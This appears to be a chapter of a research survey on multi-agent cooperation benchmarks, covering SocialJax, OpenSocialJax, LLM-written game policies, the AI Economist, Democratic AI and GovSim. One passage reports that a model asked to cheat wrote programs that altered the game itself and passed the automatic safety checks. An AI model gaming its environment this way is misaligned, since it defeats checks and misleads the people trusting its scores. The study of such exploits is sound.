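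In the experiment by Xu and colleagues in the SocialJax version of Clean Up, agents with a summed reward collected about 40 apples in 100 steps after 300,000 steps of training. The SocialJax agents, with a common reward and a budget of 300 million training steps, collected 970 apples in 1,000 steps, more than twice the rate. This supports the suspicion that the weak baseline explained much of the advantage that Xu and colleagues found for their fair objective.

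Social value orientation also worked best at its most altruistic setting. In Clean Up, the return was 1,411 at that setting and almost nothing at the selfish one. Guo and colleagues conclude that returns rise with altruism, but in all three versions of Commons Harvest, mildly altruistic agents earned slightly less than selfish ones, and returns rose only at the two strongest settings.

The suite also has a separate measure of cooperation for each game, such as the number of river squares that agents clean or, in Commons Harvest, the number of apples left on the map. The Commons Harvest measure can be misleading, because very altruistic agents may leave apples for others and nobody picks them.

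### Are the games really dilemmas?

Guo and colleagues checked each game with a Schelling diagram, as Hughes and colleagues had done for Clean Up and Harvest. Agents trained on a common reward served as cooperators, and agents trained on their own rewards as defectors. The researchers mixed the two in every proportion and averaged the rewards over 30 episodes.

SocialJax found mainly greed in Clean Up, Coop Mining and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Clean Up, for instance, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate, and a defector can then eat them without cleaning. The other six games showed fear. In the open version of Commons Harvest, a single defector badly hurt everyone else. In the version with single-entrance rooms, it took more than one defector to do this, because a defector that has stripped one room must then find its way into the other.

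The result for Coins is suspicious. A player gets a reward of 1 for taking any coin, and taking a coin of the other player's colour penalises only the other player. A skilled player should therefore get more reward by taking every coin when its partner takes only its own colour, an incentive known as greed. Yet in the diagram, a player gets more reward by cooperating when the other player cooperates. The selfish agents may have been worse at collecting coins. The Gathering and Wolfpack payoff tables from 2017 have the same weakness.

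SocialJax has no background populations or held-out scenarios, so its returns come from self-play. In the main training curves for independent PPO, all the players share one neural network, though separate networks learned equally well. The suite can test with little compute whether a group can learn to cooperate, but it doesn't test whether the group would keep cooperating with unfamiliar players. The damage one defector did in the open orchard suggests that it often wouldn't.

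### OpenSocialJax: rules that the players must discover

An agent in SocialJax can learn a game's fixed rules over millions of steps. OpenSocialJax, from October 2026, hides some of the rules and gives players only a few trials to work them out. Guo and colleagues, three of whom also worked on SocialJax, built it from two of the older games.

In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades. Players must turn dark waste into medium, then light, and finally into water. They make tools by picking up two parts in order, choosing from four kinds of basic part. Seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs work, each with a different effect. For example, part 0 followed by part 3 might lighten dark waste, while the reverse order does nothing. There are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600 possible sets of recipes. The map and the most common colour of waste also vary.

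In OpenHarvest, apples have five colours and ripen in three stages. For each colour, one hidden ranking of the stages sets how many points an apple is worth, and another sets how fast a new apple replaces it. This gives 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, sets of rules.

The dilemmas vary less than these figures suggest. Many combinations only change which tool does which job, which creates a new puzzle with much the same conflict of interest. The main experiments also used only three configurations of each game.

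A configuration stays the same for five trials of up to 400 steps, but the river or orchard resets between trials. At every step, a language model receives a text description of what its player sees and chooses one action. The software records what the player has learned from its own actions and summarises each earlier trial. The model also keeps notes, which it condenses into a short list of lessons when a trial ends. Players can't talk to one another.

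According to the prompt, only a player's own apples count towards its score. The OpenHarvest prompt also includes the rule that a patch never recovers once all its apples are eaten. The models therefore have information about the danger to the commons from the start, and taking apples at the others' expense is consistent with their instructions.

### Eight models in teams of their own

Each model first played in teams of five copies of itself:

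| Model | OpenCleanup: first apple in trial 1 (step) | First apple in later trials (step) | OpenHarvest: payoffs known at the end | Apples eaten at the best stage | Points per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 157 | 47 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 145 | 74 | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 209 | 179 | 72% | 46% | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 142 | 94 | 63% | 42% | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 299 | 188 | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
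| GLM-5.3-Flash | 237 | 153 | 73% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 390 | 257 | 69% | 37% | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 170 | 75 | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |

In OpenCleanup, almost every model improved from the first trial to the second, because its players had learned some recipes and knew the map. For several models, returns then drifted back down. Guo and colleagues traced this decline to cleaning becoming concentrated among fewer players. They measured the effective number of cleaners as 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is player i's share of the cleaning. This is 5 if all five players clean equally and 1 if one player does all the cleaning. For nearly every model, the number fell from trial to trial.

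Fewer cleaners might just mean a sensible division of labour, so the researchers also measured total cleaning. It stayed high for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, whose returns held steady or rose. Both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which points to free-riding. In one GPT-6-Luna team, a player noted after the second trial that it had eaten 39 apples without firing. A teammate had cleared 49 squares of waste and eaten nothing.

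Every team in OpenHarvest ran out of apples before the trial ended. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 players kept their orchards going the longest, but even they did worse after the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of these players concluded that saving apples wasn't worthwhile because others would take them.

Cooperation explains only part of Claude's higher score. Dividing points by the average value of an apple gives roughly 16 apples per player for Claude and 14 for the other models. Claude also earned more per apple because it usually ate apples at the best stage. The other models identified a similar number of the payoffs but often ate too early. Waiting also requires restraint, because another player may eat an apple left to ripen, so the score can't fully separate patience from good timing.

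### Five different models in one game

Guo and colleagues also tested a mixed team with one player from each of five models. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, but Claude's player earned far less than it had in that team. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped limiting its harvesting. The orchard died as early as it did in the other models' single-model teams, and Claude's return fell to their level.

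Self-interest could explain the behavior in both games, though it may look like generosity in the first and disillusionment in the second. To draw Schelling diagrams, the researchers had GPT-6-Luna play every part and added an instruction telling each player to care either about the whole group or only about its own score. In OpenHarvest, defecting always gave a player a higher score. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator scored higher than a player in a group where everyone defected, because there are no apples without cleaning. A selfish player may therefore do best by cleaning if it expects the others to clean too little.

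The mixed game is closer to what Melting Pot tests than anything in SocialJax, because the models play with partners unlike themselves. But it covers only one combination of models, in three configurations per game.

### Language models that write the policy

A language model can also write a program that plays the game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), the model writes a Python function that takes the game state and a player's number and returns that player's next action. Ten players then run the same function. The model revises its code based on the results and tries again, for three rounds.

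Gallego compared two kinds of feedback. One gave the model only the average reward per player. The other added efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, the four measures that Perolat and colleagues introduced. The table shows efficiency, averaged over three runs:

| Game and model | First attempt | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
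| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Clean Up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Clean Up, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

The extra measures made little difference in Gathering but seemed to help in Clean Up. Gallego explains that too little cleaning and too much can produce the same low reward, though they call for opposite corrections. Low sustainability suggests too little cleaning, and low equality suggests too much. With the extra measures, Gemini wrote code that sent out more cleaners as pollution rose, whereas with the reward alone its code gave a few players fixed cleaning roles. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the results overlapped. Gemini's runs in Clean Up ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with the reward alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with the extra measures.

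These programs see the whole map, including every player's position. Gallego's learning baseline was a lookup table trained for 1,000 episodes, so its poor results (−0.16 in Clean Up) don't show that these programs beat modern neural networks.

Direct access to the game also creates a security problem. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to cheat, it wrote five programs that altered the game itself, for instance by moving a player straight onto an apple. All five passed the automatic safety checks, and they raised the cheater's reward up to 59-fold.

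In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego added a second language model that rewrites the prompts, feedback and helper functions that the first one uses. Some runs aimed to maximize total reward in Clean Up, and others the reward of the worst-off player. With Gemini writing the policies, runs with the first goal reached an efficiency of 3.20, but the worst-off player finished at −211 because each cleaning shot in this version takes 1 point from the player who fires it. Runs with the second goal reached nearly the same efficiency, 3.16, and the worst-off player finished with 290 points. Most of the programs for the second goal had the players take turns cleaning, based on each player's number and the clock.

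### Why one program for everyone removes the dilemma

The rotation looks like cooperation, but nobody in these experiments has to decide whether to cooperate. Write Vᵢ(π₁, …, π_N) for the expected reward of player i when the players run programs π₁ to π_N. Gallego's method looks for a single program π that does well when everyone runs it, for example one that maximises the sum of all the Vᵢ(π, …, π). This is a joint optimisation problem. Among self-interested players, cooperation would also have to be an equilibrium, so that no player i could gain by switching alone to another program π′:

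Vᵢ(π, …, π) ≥ Vᵢ(π, …, π′, …, π).

The search doesn't impose this condition. In the three-player coin game, each player earns 1.5 if the shared program contributes the coin and 1.0 if it keeps it. A search over shared programs will select the one that contributes even if it maximizes only one player's payoff, because any change to the code changes how all three players act. But a player that could edit only its own copy would keep its coin and earn 2.0.

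An even clearer case comes from Clean Up, where the player that finished at −211 could have stood still and lost nothing, as long as nobody fined it. The fairer rotation may not be stable either, because a player that skipped its turn would avoid the loss from cleaning while the others kept the river clean. Gallego also describes the programs as solutions to a coordination problem rather than equilibria among self-interested agents.

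There can still be a dilemma if each player submits its own program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, study games in which the players can also read one another's code, which makes new equilibria possible. In the coin game, each player could submit a program that contributes only if the other two programs are identical to it. If one player changed their program, the other two would keep their coins, and that player would earn at most 1.0 instead of 1.5. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that language models wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs in such games.

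*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) asked two language models for strategies with different attitudes, then had one of the models turn them into functions that cooperate or defect based on the history of play. Strategies from different sources can then meet in the same game and come into conflict, even if their programs aren't readable.

### What varies when the agent varies

When SocialJax compares exchange ratios, it keeps the algorithm the same and changes the reward. One could call this a comparison of agents with different degrees of altruism or, equally, a comparison of institutions, because a rule that made players hand over part of their income would produce the same reward formula. The total reward is also the same under both descriptions, because the transfers cancel out across the group. Which description fits depends on whether the agents' designer or somebody with authority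 over the agents sets the ratio.

An agent built on a prompted model includes its prompt, memory and settings as well as the model. One added instruction made GPT-6-Luna a cooperator or a defector. The models in OpenSocialJax also ran with different amounts of reasoning, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with none, so the ranking compares models together with their settings. Comparisons with people also depend on the setup. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), humans and GPT-4-based agents play Commons Harvest under the same rules, but people watch a screen while an adapter turns the game into text for the model. Some agents fit neither description. Mao and Perrault, for example, train a language model further with reinforcement learning.

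When a model generates programs, the tools around it can matter more than the model itself. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gemini reached an efficiency of 1.93 in Clean Up with the original tools, and Claude Sonnet reached 0.86. After the second model rewrote the tools to raise efficiency, Gemini reached 3.20 and Claude Sonnet 3.12. A benchmark that used only the original tools would have shown a large difference between two models that perform almost equally well with the rewritten tools.

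Scores for the three kinds of agent aren't comparable, even in games with nearly the same name. Clean Up has seven players in SocialJax, five in OpenCleanup and ten in Gallego's experiments, where players also lose points for cleaning and see the whole map. A fairer test would give every agent the same view of the same game and let each player's code, prompt or network change independently of the others'.

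## The AI Economist: comparing tax rules over agents that keep learning

The reward exchange in SocialJax resembles a flat income tax whose proceeds go to the other players. Real tax systems have several brackets, and people respond to them by working less or by timing their income. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) compared four tax rules in a simulated economy. Under one rule, a learning program set the rates while the workers were still learning. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) published a peer-reviewed version under the same main title, with more maps and up to ten workers.

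### Builders and gatherers

In the basic version, four agents move around a grid where wood and stone appear at random on certain squares. An agent can turn one unit of each into a house, which pays 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins depending on the agent's skill. Agents can also trade wood and stone for coins, and every action requires labour. An episode has 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax periods.

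An agent with C coins that has done L units of labour has the utility

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

and its reward at each step is the change in u. The constant η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. At η = 0.5, for example, an agent has to go from 100 to 400 coins to gain as much utility as it got from its first 100.

Without taxes, the agents divided the work. In a typical episode, the two least skilled gathered and sold materials, and the most skilled bought materials and built houses. Total income was high but very unequally distributed. The problem is how to share income without discouraging work. This isn't a social dilemma in the sense used so far, because a tax that helps the poorer agents makes the richest one pay for it.

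### What the planner maximises

A fifth program, the planner, chooses tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each period. It observes the map, the trades and the agents' coins, but not their skills or labour. All the agents face the same rates, and the revenue goes back to them in equal shares.

The planner's main objective is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is the corrected Gini measure that Wei and colleagues also use, which runs from 0 to 1. For four agents with x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃ ≤ x₄ coins, the product simplifies to

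2x₁ + (4/3)x₂ + (2/3)x₃ + 0·x₄.

If four agents hold 100, 100, 200 and 600 coins, the score is 467. Another coin for the poorest agent adds 2, but another coin for the richest adds nothing unless the tax redistributes some of it. The objective therefore favours the poor quite strongly, though it may sound like a neutral compromise. It also doesn't account for how hard anyone worked.

Zheng and colleagues also used a second objective, an average of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to those with lower incomes. Unlike the first objective, it takes labour into account.

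### Training workers and planner together

Training is unstable because the workers' rewards change whenever the planner changes the tax rates, and the planner's reward changes whenever the workers change their behaviour. High random taxes early in training can make even useful work unrewarding, so that workers learn to do nothing.

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by training in two phases. The workers first learned in an economy without taxes. They then continued under one of the four tax rules for 400 million steps, while a cap on the rates rose gradually from 10 to 100 per cent. The planner got a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random, which exposed the workers to many rates.

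In the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues introduced labour costs gradually, then exposed the workers to random taxes before the planner began to optimise. When the planner began too early, it failed to improve its objective, partly because the workers were still behaving badly for reasons unrelated to the tax.

### Four tax rules

The four rules were no tax, the US federal schedule for a single person, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and the planner's own schedule. The US schedule has rates from 10 to 37 per cent, with 1 coin standing for $1,000. An agent that earns 50 coins in a period pays 6.9 coins in tax.

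The Saez formula gives the best tax rate at income z for a simple economy in which everyone makes a single decision about how much to work:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z)e).

Here G(z) is the weight the government gives to people who earn more than z, and α(z) depends on how many people earn about z compared with how many earn more. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1 per cent more of each coin they earn. With G = 0.4 and α = 1.5, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the tax rate from 31 per cent to 12 per cent.

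In the 2020 experiments, every tax reduced productivity (total income), but the learned schedule reduced it the least and raised equality the most. It therefore beat the other two taxes however one weighs the two measures. Compared with no tax, it raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, so their product rose by about 31 per cent. The product was 16 per cent higher than under the Saez formula. Whether the learned schedule beat no tax depends on the weights, since someone who cared only about productivity would choose no tax.

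The learned schedule had an advantage because the planner was trained on the measure used to rank the schedules. The Saez formula optimized a somewhat different objective, and legislators wrote the US schedule for a very different economy.

In the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues made the comparison more favourable to the Saez formula by using the elasticity that worked best for it, about 3, which they found by searching over many values. An ordinary regression on the agents' incomes gave about 0.87. With the higher value, the learned schedule led by 12 per cent with four agents and 8.6 per cent with ten, or by 8 and 2 per cent on the utility measure.

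The mismatch in elasticity comes partly from trade. When the best builder faces a higher tax, it buys less wood and stone. Prices fall and the gatherers earn less, although their own incomes never reach the bracket where the tax rose. The Saez formula assumes that each person's response to a tax doesn't change anyone else's income. In a one-step economy where this assumption holds, the planner learned nearly the same rates as the formula gives, which suggests that the training method works.

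In one of four further maps, where water separated some agents from most of the resources, the learned schedule was not significantly better than the US schedule on equality times productivity. The US schedule often scored higher than the Saez formula on this measure, especially with ten agents, but always scored lower on the utility measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related criticism that the ranking depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the assumption that people respond to taxes only in the ways the simulation allows. The simulated agents can't hide income, for instance.

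In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), who include one of the researchers behind the AI Economist, object to the learned tax rates. They note that the rates in the original study exceeded 50 per cent at all income levels and reached 80 per cent on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. The political objection is fair, but the rates alone make the schedule look harsher on the poor than it was. Everyone paid the lower-income rate on their first coins and received an equal share of the revenue, so the less skilled agents gained overall.

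Researchers have since extended the approach more than they have repeated the original test. Some of the original team applied it to Covid-19 lockdowns. *LLM Economist* (2025) replaced the learning agents with up to 100 language-model agents with written personas, and its language-model planner came close to the Saez rates. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) trains models of whole economies in seconds, with up to hundreds of thousands of learning agents. These results show that simulated economies can now be larger and trained faster, but they don't confirm the 12 or 16 per cent lead.

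### Tax avoidance

The workers also learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which lowers their total tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 60 per cent on the first 100 coins in a period and 20 per cent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 60 + 60 = 120. If it earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other, it pays only 60 + 20 = 80. An agent can do this by saving up wood and stone and building many houses at once.

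In 2020, Zheng and colleagues saw this behaviour under both the Saez formula and the learned schedule, which had lower rates on some high incomes than on lower ones, but not under the US schedule, where rates rise with income and alternating would cost more. The learned schedule kept its lead despite the avoidance. A test with workers trained only without taxes would have missed the loophole, because those workers would have had no reason to bunch their income.

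### What "the same agent" means under new rules

A benchmark that varies the institution is supposed to hold the agents fixed, but here the workers' behaviour changes with the tax. Freezing their policies would prevent this but create another problem, as a small example shows.

A skilled worker can work a long day, which earns 100 coins and takes effort worth 40, or a short day, which earns 60 and takes effort worth 10. An unskilled worker always earns 20. A flat tax takes part of both incomes and splits the money equally between them. Without a tax, the skilled worker prefers the long day, which leaves 100 − 40 = 60 after subtracting effort, to the short day, which leaves 60 − 10 = 50.

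| Tax | Skilled worker's day | Skilled worker's coins | Unskilled worker's coins | Total | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Long | 100 | 20 | 120 | 40 |
| 40%, frozen or retrained | Long | 84 | 36 | 120 | 72 |
| 60%, frozen | Long | 76 | 44 | 120 | 88 |
| 60%, retrained | Short | 48 | 32 | 80 | 64 |

At 60 per cent, the skilled worker gets 76 − 40 = 36 from the long day and 48 − 10 = 38 from the short day, so a worker that can adapt switches to the short day. The 60 per cent tax therefore scores worse than the 40 per cent tax once the worker has adapted, although it scores better with frozen policies. With frozen policies, a tax of 100 per cent would score highest, because nobody would work less. When Zheng and colleagues tried complete redistribution on agents that could adapt, incomes were almost perfectly equal but productivity was very low.

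"The AI Economist" states that there is "little point" in training a planner on agents with fixed policies. Economists know the problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that behaviour observed under an old economic policy is a poor guide to behaviour under a new one. A test with fixed agents can still show what happens when a rule first takes effect, before anyone has adjusted.

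The AI Economist holds fixed how its workers learn and what they can do. The learning algorithm, neural network design, utility function, labour costs and mix of skills are the same under every tax. In 2020, every tax run also started from workers that had already trained without taxes. Workers observe the current tax rates even in the untaxed economy, where all rates are zero, so that the same network fits every rule. A rule that added an action would be harder to accommodate. CoopEval avoids this difficulty by using language models.

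In 2022, Zheng and colleagues said that their approach avoids the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to each policy. This is true inside the simulation, but Tacchetti and colleagues point out that such results can only be as good as the model of the economy and its fit to the data.

Retraining also makes it hard to tell why workers do badly under a rule. The rule may have discouraged them, or the algorithm may have failed to learn. Repeated runs in the 2022 study produced similar tax schedules, which suggests the results weren't due to luck, but all the runs could share the same weakness in the algorithm.

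### The choice of learner in the commons game

Caftory and colleagues found an example of such a weakness in the commons game, where apples grow back only near other apples. They trained agents on the ordinary reward with two algorithms. With DQN, an older method that learns repeatedly from stored experience, the agents ruined the orchard and later recovered, as in the original study. With PPO, which learns only from recent experience, they ruined it and never recovered, even with much more training. The 2020 tax study used PPO. The game's rules were the same for both algorithms, so a test of a new rule could give different results depending on the algorithm.

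Their main experiment doesn't vary the rules either, although its title speaks of regulating behaviour. The apples, the map and the beam stay as they were. What changes is the reward from which the PPO agents learn:

1. The agents play whole episodes, and a program scores each one on a social measure, such as efficiency.
2. A neural network learns to predict rewards for single actions, in such a way that the better of two episodes gets the higher total.
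3. Each agent then learns from these predicted rewards instead of from the apples it eats.

Agents trained this way avoided the collapse. In one variant, the network learned on its own to give a lower reward for eating an isolated apple. The harvest was also divided more equally when the measure was efficiency times equality than when it was efficiency alone.

A planner that taxes agents changes which actions serve their interests but leaves the interests as they are. Caftory and colleagues replace the interests, so their method is a way to build agents. It would work as regulation only if the regulator controlled how all the agents learn.

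Other learned regulators do act on the players from outside. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a planner for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that could reward or penalise the players at a cost. It rewarded cooperation at first, but the rewards became expensive as cooperation spread, and the planner switched to penalising defectors.

### People as the players

People adapt to new rules on their own, although nobody can retrain them from scratch. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested one learned tax schedule on groups of four online workers, who earned real money. They had to simplify the game so that players couldn't trade and only building counted as labour. They also cut the tax bracket thresholds to a third because people produced less than the trained agents.

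The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no tax. On the utility measure, it beat all three other rules. Unlike the trained agents, people blocked one another's way to the wood and stone. The researchers dropped 14 of the 125 episodes because the group had earned fewer than 1,000 coins, which often meant connection problems or idle players. Both measures include productivity, so dropping these episodes could have helped any rule that made people give up.

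Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, made people central to the design and let them vote on the rules. Four players take part in a public goods game. In each round, a "head" player gets 10 coins and three "tail" players get the same smaller amount each, or also 10. Everyone decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent. A rule then divides the fund. The researchers started with three rules from political philosophy:

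- Strict egalitarian: everyone gets an equal share.
- Libertarian: each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution.
- Liberal egalitarian: each player's share depends on what fraction of their own coins they contributed.

Suppose the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins, and the rules divide it as follows:

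| Rule | Head player | Each tail player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player ends the round with 8.9 coins, including the 5 kept back, but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. In the experiments, tail players soon learned to contribute under this rule, but head players didn't. Under equal shares, contributions declined over time, as they usually do in public goods games.

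To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. New groups of people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The votes set each rule's chance of being used in a final, paid block, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

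The learned rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian one and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. It resembled the liberal egalitarian rule but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When the tail players had only 2 coins each, it was no more popular than the liberal egalitarian rule. It also won 63.3 per cent of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote.

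This compares rules more cleanly than the tax experiments with trained agents do, because the same people experience both rules and no training algorithm affects how they respond. But votes don't measure welfare. The three tail players can always outvote the head player, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of majority tyranny.

They also tested the AI Economist's assumption that self-interested learning agents can stand in for people. They designed another rule in the same way, but used virtual players that had learned to maximise their own return. With unequal endowments, this rule gave most of the fund to the tail players. Real head players quickly stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Overall, 57.2 per cent of people preferred the rule based on human data. With equal endowments, the two rules were almost identical and equally popular. Training a planner on self-interested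 agents can therefore produce a rule that works well for people in some conditions and badly in others, and a test with people is needed to tell which.

Virtual players trained to imitate people also pose a problem when the rules change. As Tacchetti and colleagues explain, these players learn from people who played under earlier rules, and the search then uses them to predict behaviour under a rule nobody has tried. They can respond to what happens in the game, but they respond in ways learned under the old rules, much as a frozen policy does.

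A later method, HCMD-zero, updates the virtual players repeatedly. It starts with a random rule, collects people's votes, trains new virtual players on the data and uses them to design the next rule. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that this process offers no protection against strategic players. If people know that their behaviour will shape the next rule, they may play and vote to make it favour them.

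## GovSim: language-model agents sharing a resource, with and without rules

Language models, like people, can adapt to a new rule without retraining. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to test whether groups of language models can share a resource without depleting it. The paper compared models under one set of rules. Later researchers let the models in such groups vote on norms or write binding laws.

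### Two months at the lake

In the fishery setting, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and all five catch their fish at the same time.
2. Everyone learns how much each of the others caught.
3. The agents discuss whatever they like in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

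If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch anything more. Otherwise the game lasts 12 months. The other two settings use the same arithmetic. In the pasture setting, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on 100 hectares of grass. In the pollution setting, factory owners decide how much to produce, and each pallet of goods pollutes 1 per cent of a river.

The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch x that lets a stock of h recover, so that 2(h − x) ≥ h. This is half the stock, or 10 tons per agent when the lake is full. The table shows two months under three plans:

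| Catch per agent | Stock, month 1 | Left after fishing | Stock, month 2 | Left after fishing | Stock, month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 12 tons | 100 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 tons | 100 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

If the agents keep taking 12 tons each, together they will try to take 60 tons in month 3, when only 40 are left. An extra two tons per agent is thus enough to empty the lake within three months.

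An agent can still gain by overfishing if the others then catch less to let the stock recover. Suppose one agent takes 30 tons in month 1 and the other four take 10 each. The remaining 30 tons grow to 60, so the group can catch only 10 tons in month 2, or 2 each, if the lake is to fill up again. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 32 tons and each of the others gets 12, whereas each would have gotten 20 if all five had taken 10 a month. The group's total falls from 100 tons to 80.

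The main scores are survival time (the number of months before the collapse) and survival rate (the share of runs that last all 12 months). GovSim also measures the catch, how equally the agents share it, and "over-usage". The paper's definition of over-usage counts only the times when a single agent takes more than the whole group's threshold, so the agents who ruin the lake by taking 12 tons each would have an over-usage of zero.

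### The models of 2024

Piatti and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, which they wrote to encourage neither cooperation nor greed. Each group consisted of five copies of one model and played five times in each setting. These are some of the results, averaged over the three settings:

| Model | Survival rate | Survival time (months) | Total catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
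| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 20 |

Each agent catches 20 if the group empties the lake in the first month, and 120 if the group fishes sustainably for a year. Seven other models in the main comparison never lasted the year and survived for less than two months on average. The order of the top three models is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for their survival times overlap.

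Collapse can result from poor reasoning as well as greed. Piatti and colleagues gave the models separate reasoning tests, such as choosing a sustainable catch without group discussion. The best models chose sustainably at most 30 per cent of the time. Accuracy on this test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time between models. This suggests that GovSim measured foresight and arithmetic at least as much as willingness to cooperate, although more capable models may simply do better on both the test and the simulation.

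The best groups were also vulnerable to selfish newcomers. When an agent instructed to act purely selfishly joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one run, the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### Removing the discussion, adding a number

When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four models that had survived in more than 10 per cent of their runs, over-usage rose by 22 per cent. With discussion, the agents usually agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level, and about half of what they said was negotiation.

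The researchers also tested most of the models with a hint based on universalization, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Survival time rose by four months on average, and the catch per agent by 29 units.

The universalization hint combines a moral idea with the answer to a calculation. Silverio and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility Study* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) with small, recent open models and a wider range of hints. Universalization helped again, but mainly because the hint included a number. Hints with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

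Silverio and colleagues also contradict the original finding that only the largest models can sustain the resource. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with about 14 billion parameters, sustained it too. Two earlier reproductions had mostly confirmed the pattern with size. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, tested only the fishery, with three runs per condition. Large models sustained the fishery even without the hint, but small ones needed the hint. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained to reason did better than general models of similar size, and that older models gained most from explicit limits, as one would expect if newer models can work out the limit themselves. The 2024 ranking is therefore a poor guide to how current models would do.

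### One set of rules for every model

In the original comparison, different models run under the same rules. Each agent may take as much as it likes, everyone sees all the catches, and nobody can punish anyone. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that all GovSim agents have the same role and the same right to harvest. A group can agree on a quota, but its members don't have to keep to it, so the quota counts as part of the agents' behaviour.

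Removing the discussion is an exception, because it changes what the agents may do while the model stays the same. The universalization hint is closer to a change in the agent. The rules already imply the number in the hint, so it saves the agent a calculation but adds no right or duty.

Several follow-up studies also vary the agents. Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and found that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave more like them. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same model for every agent and varies the relationships between them. Neither study adds a binding rule about the catch.

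### Laws written in Python

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) lets agents in a GovSim fishery write laws that the software enforces, and adds a risk of starvation. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less has to use its savings, and if these run out, it leaves the game permanently.

The lake has three versions. In the abundant version, the capacity stays at 100, so the group can catch 50 units per round and needs only 35. In the tight version, the capacity gradually falls to 65, which allows a catch of 32.5. In the fatal version, it falls to 56, which allows 28, enough for exactly four agents.

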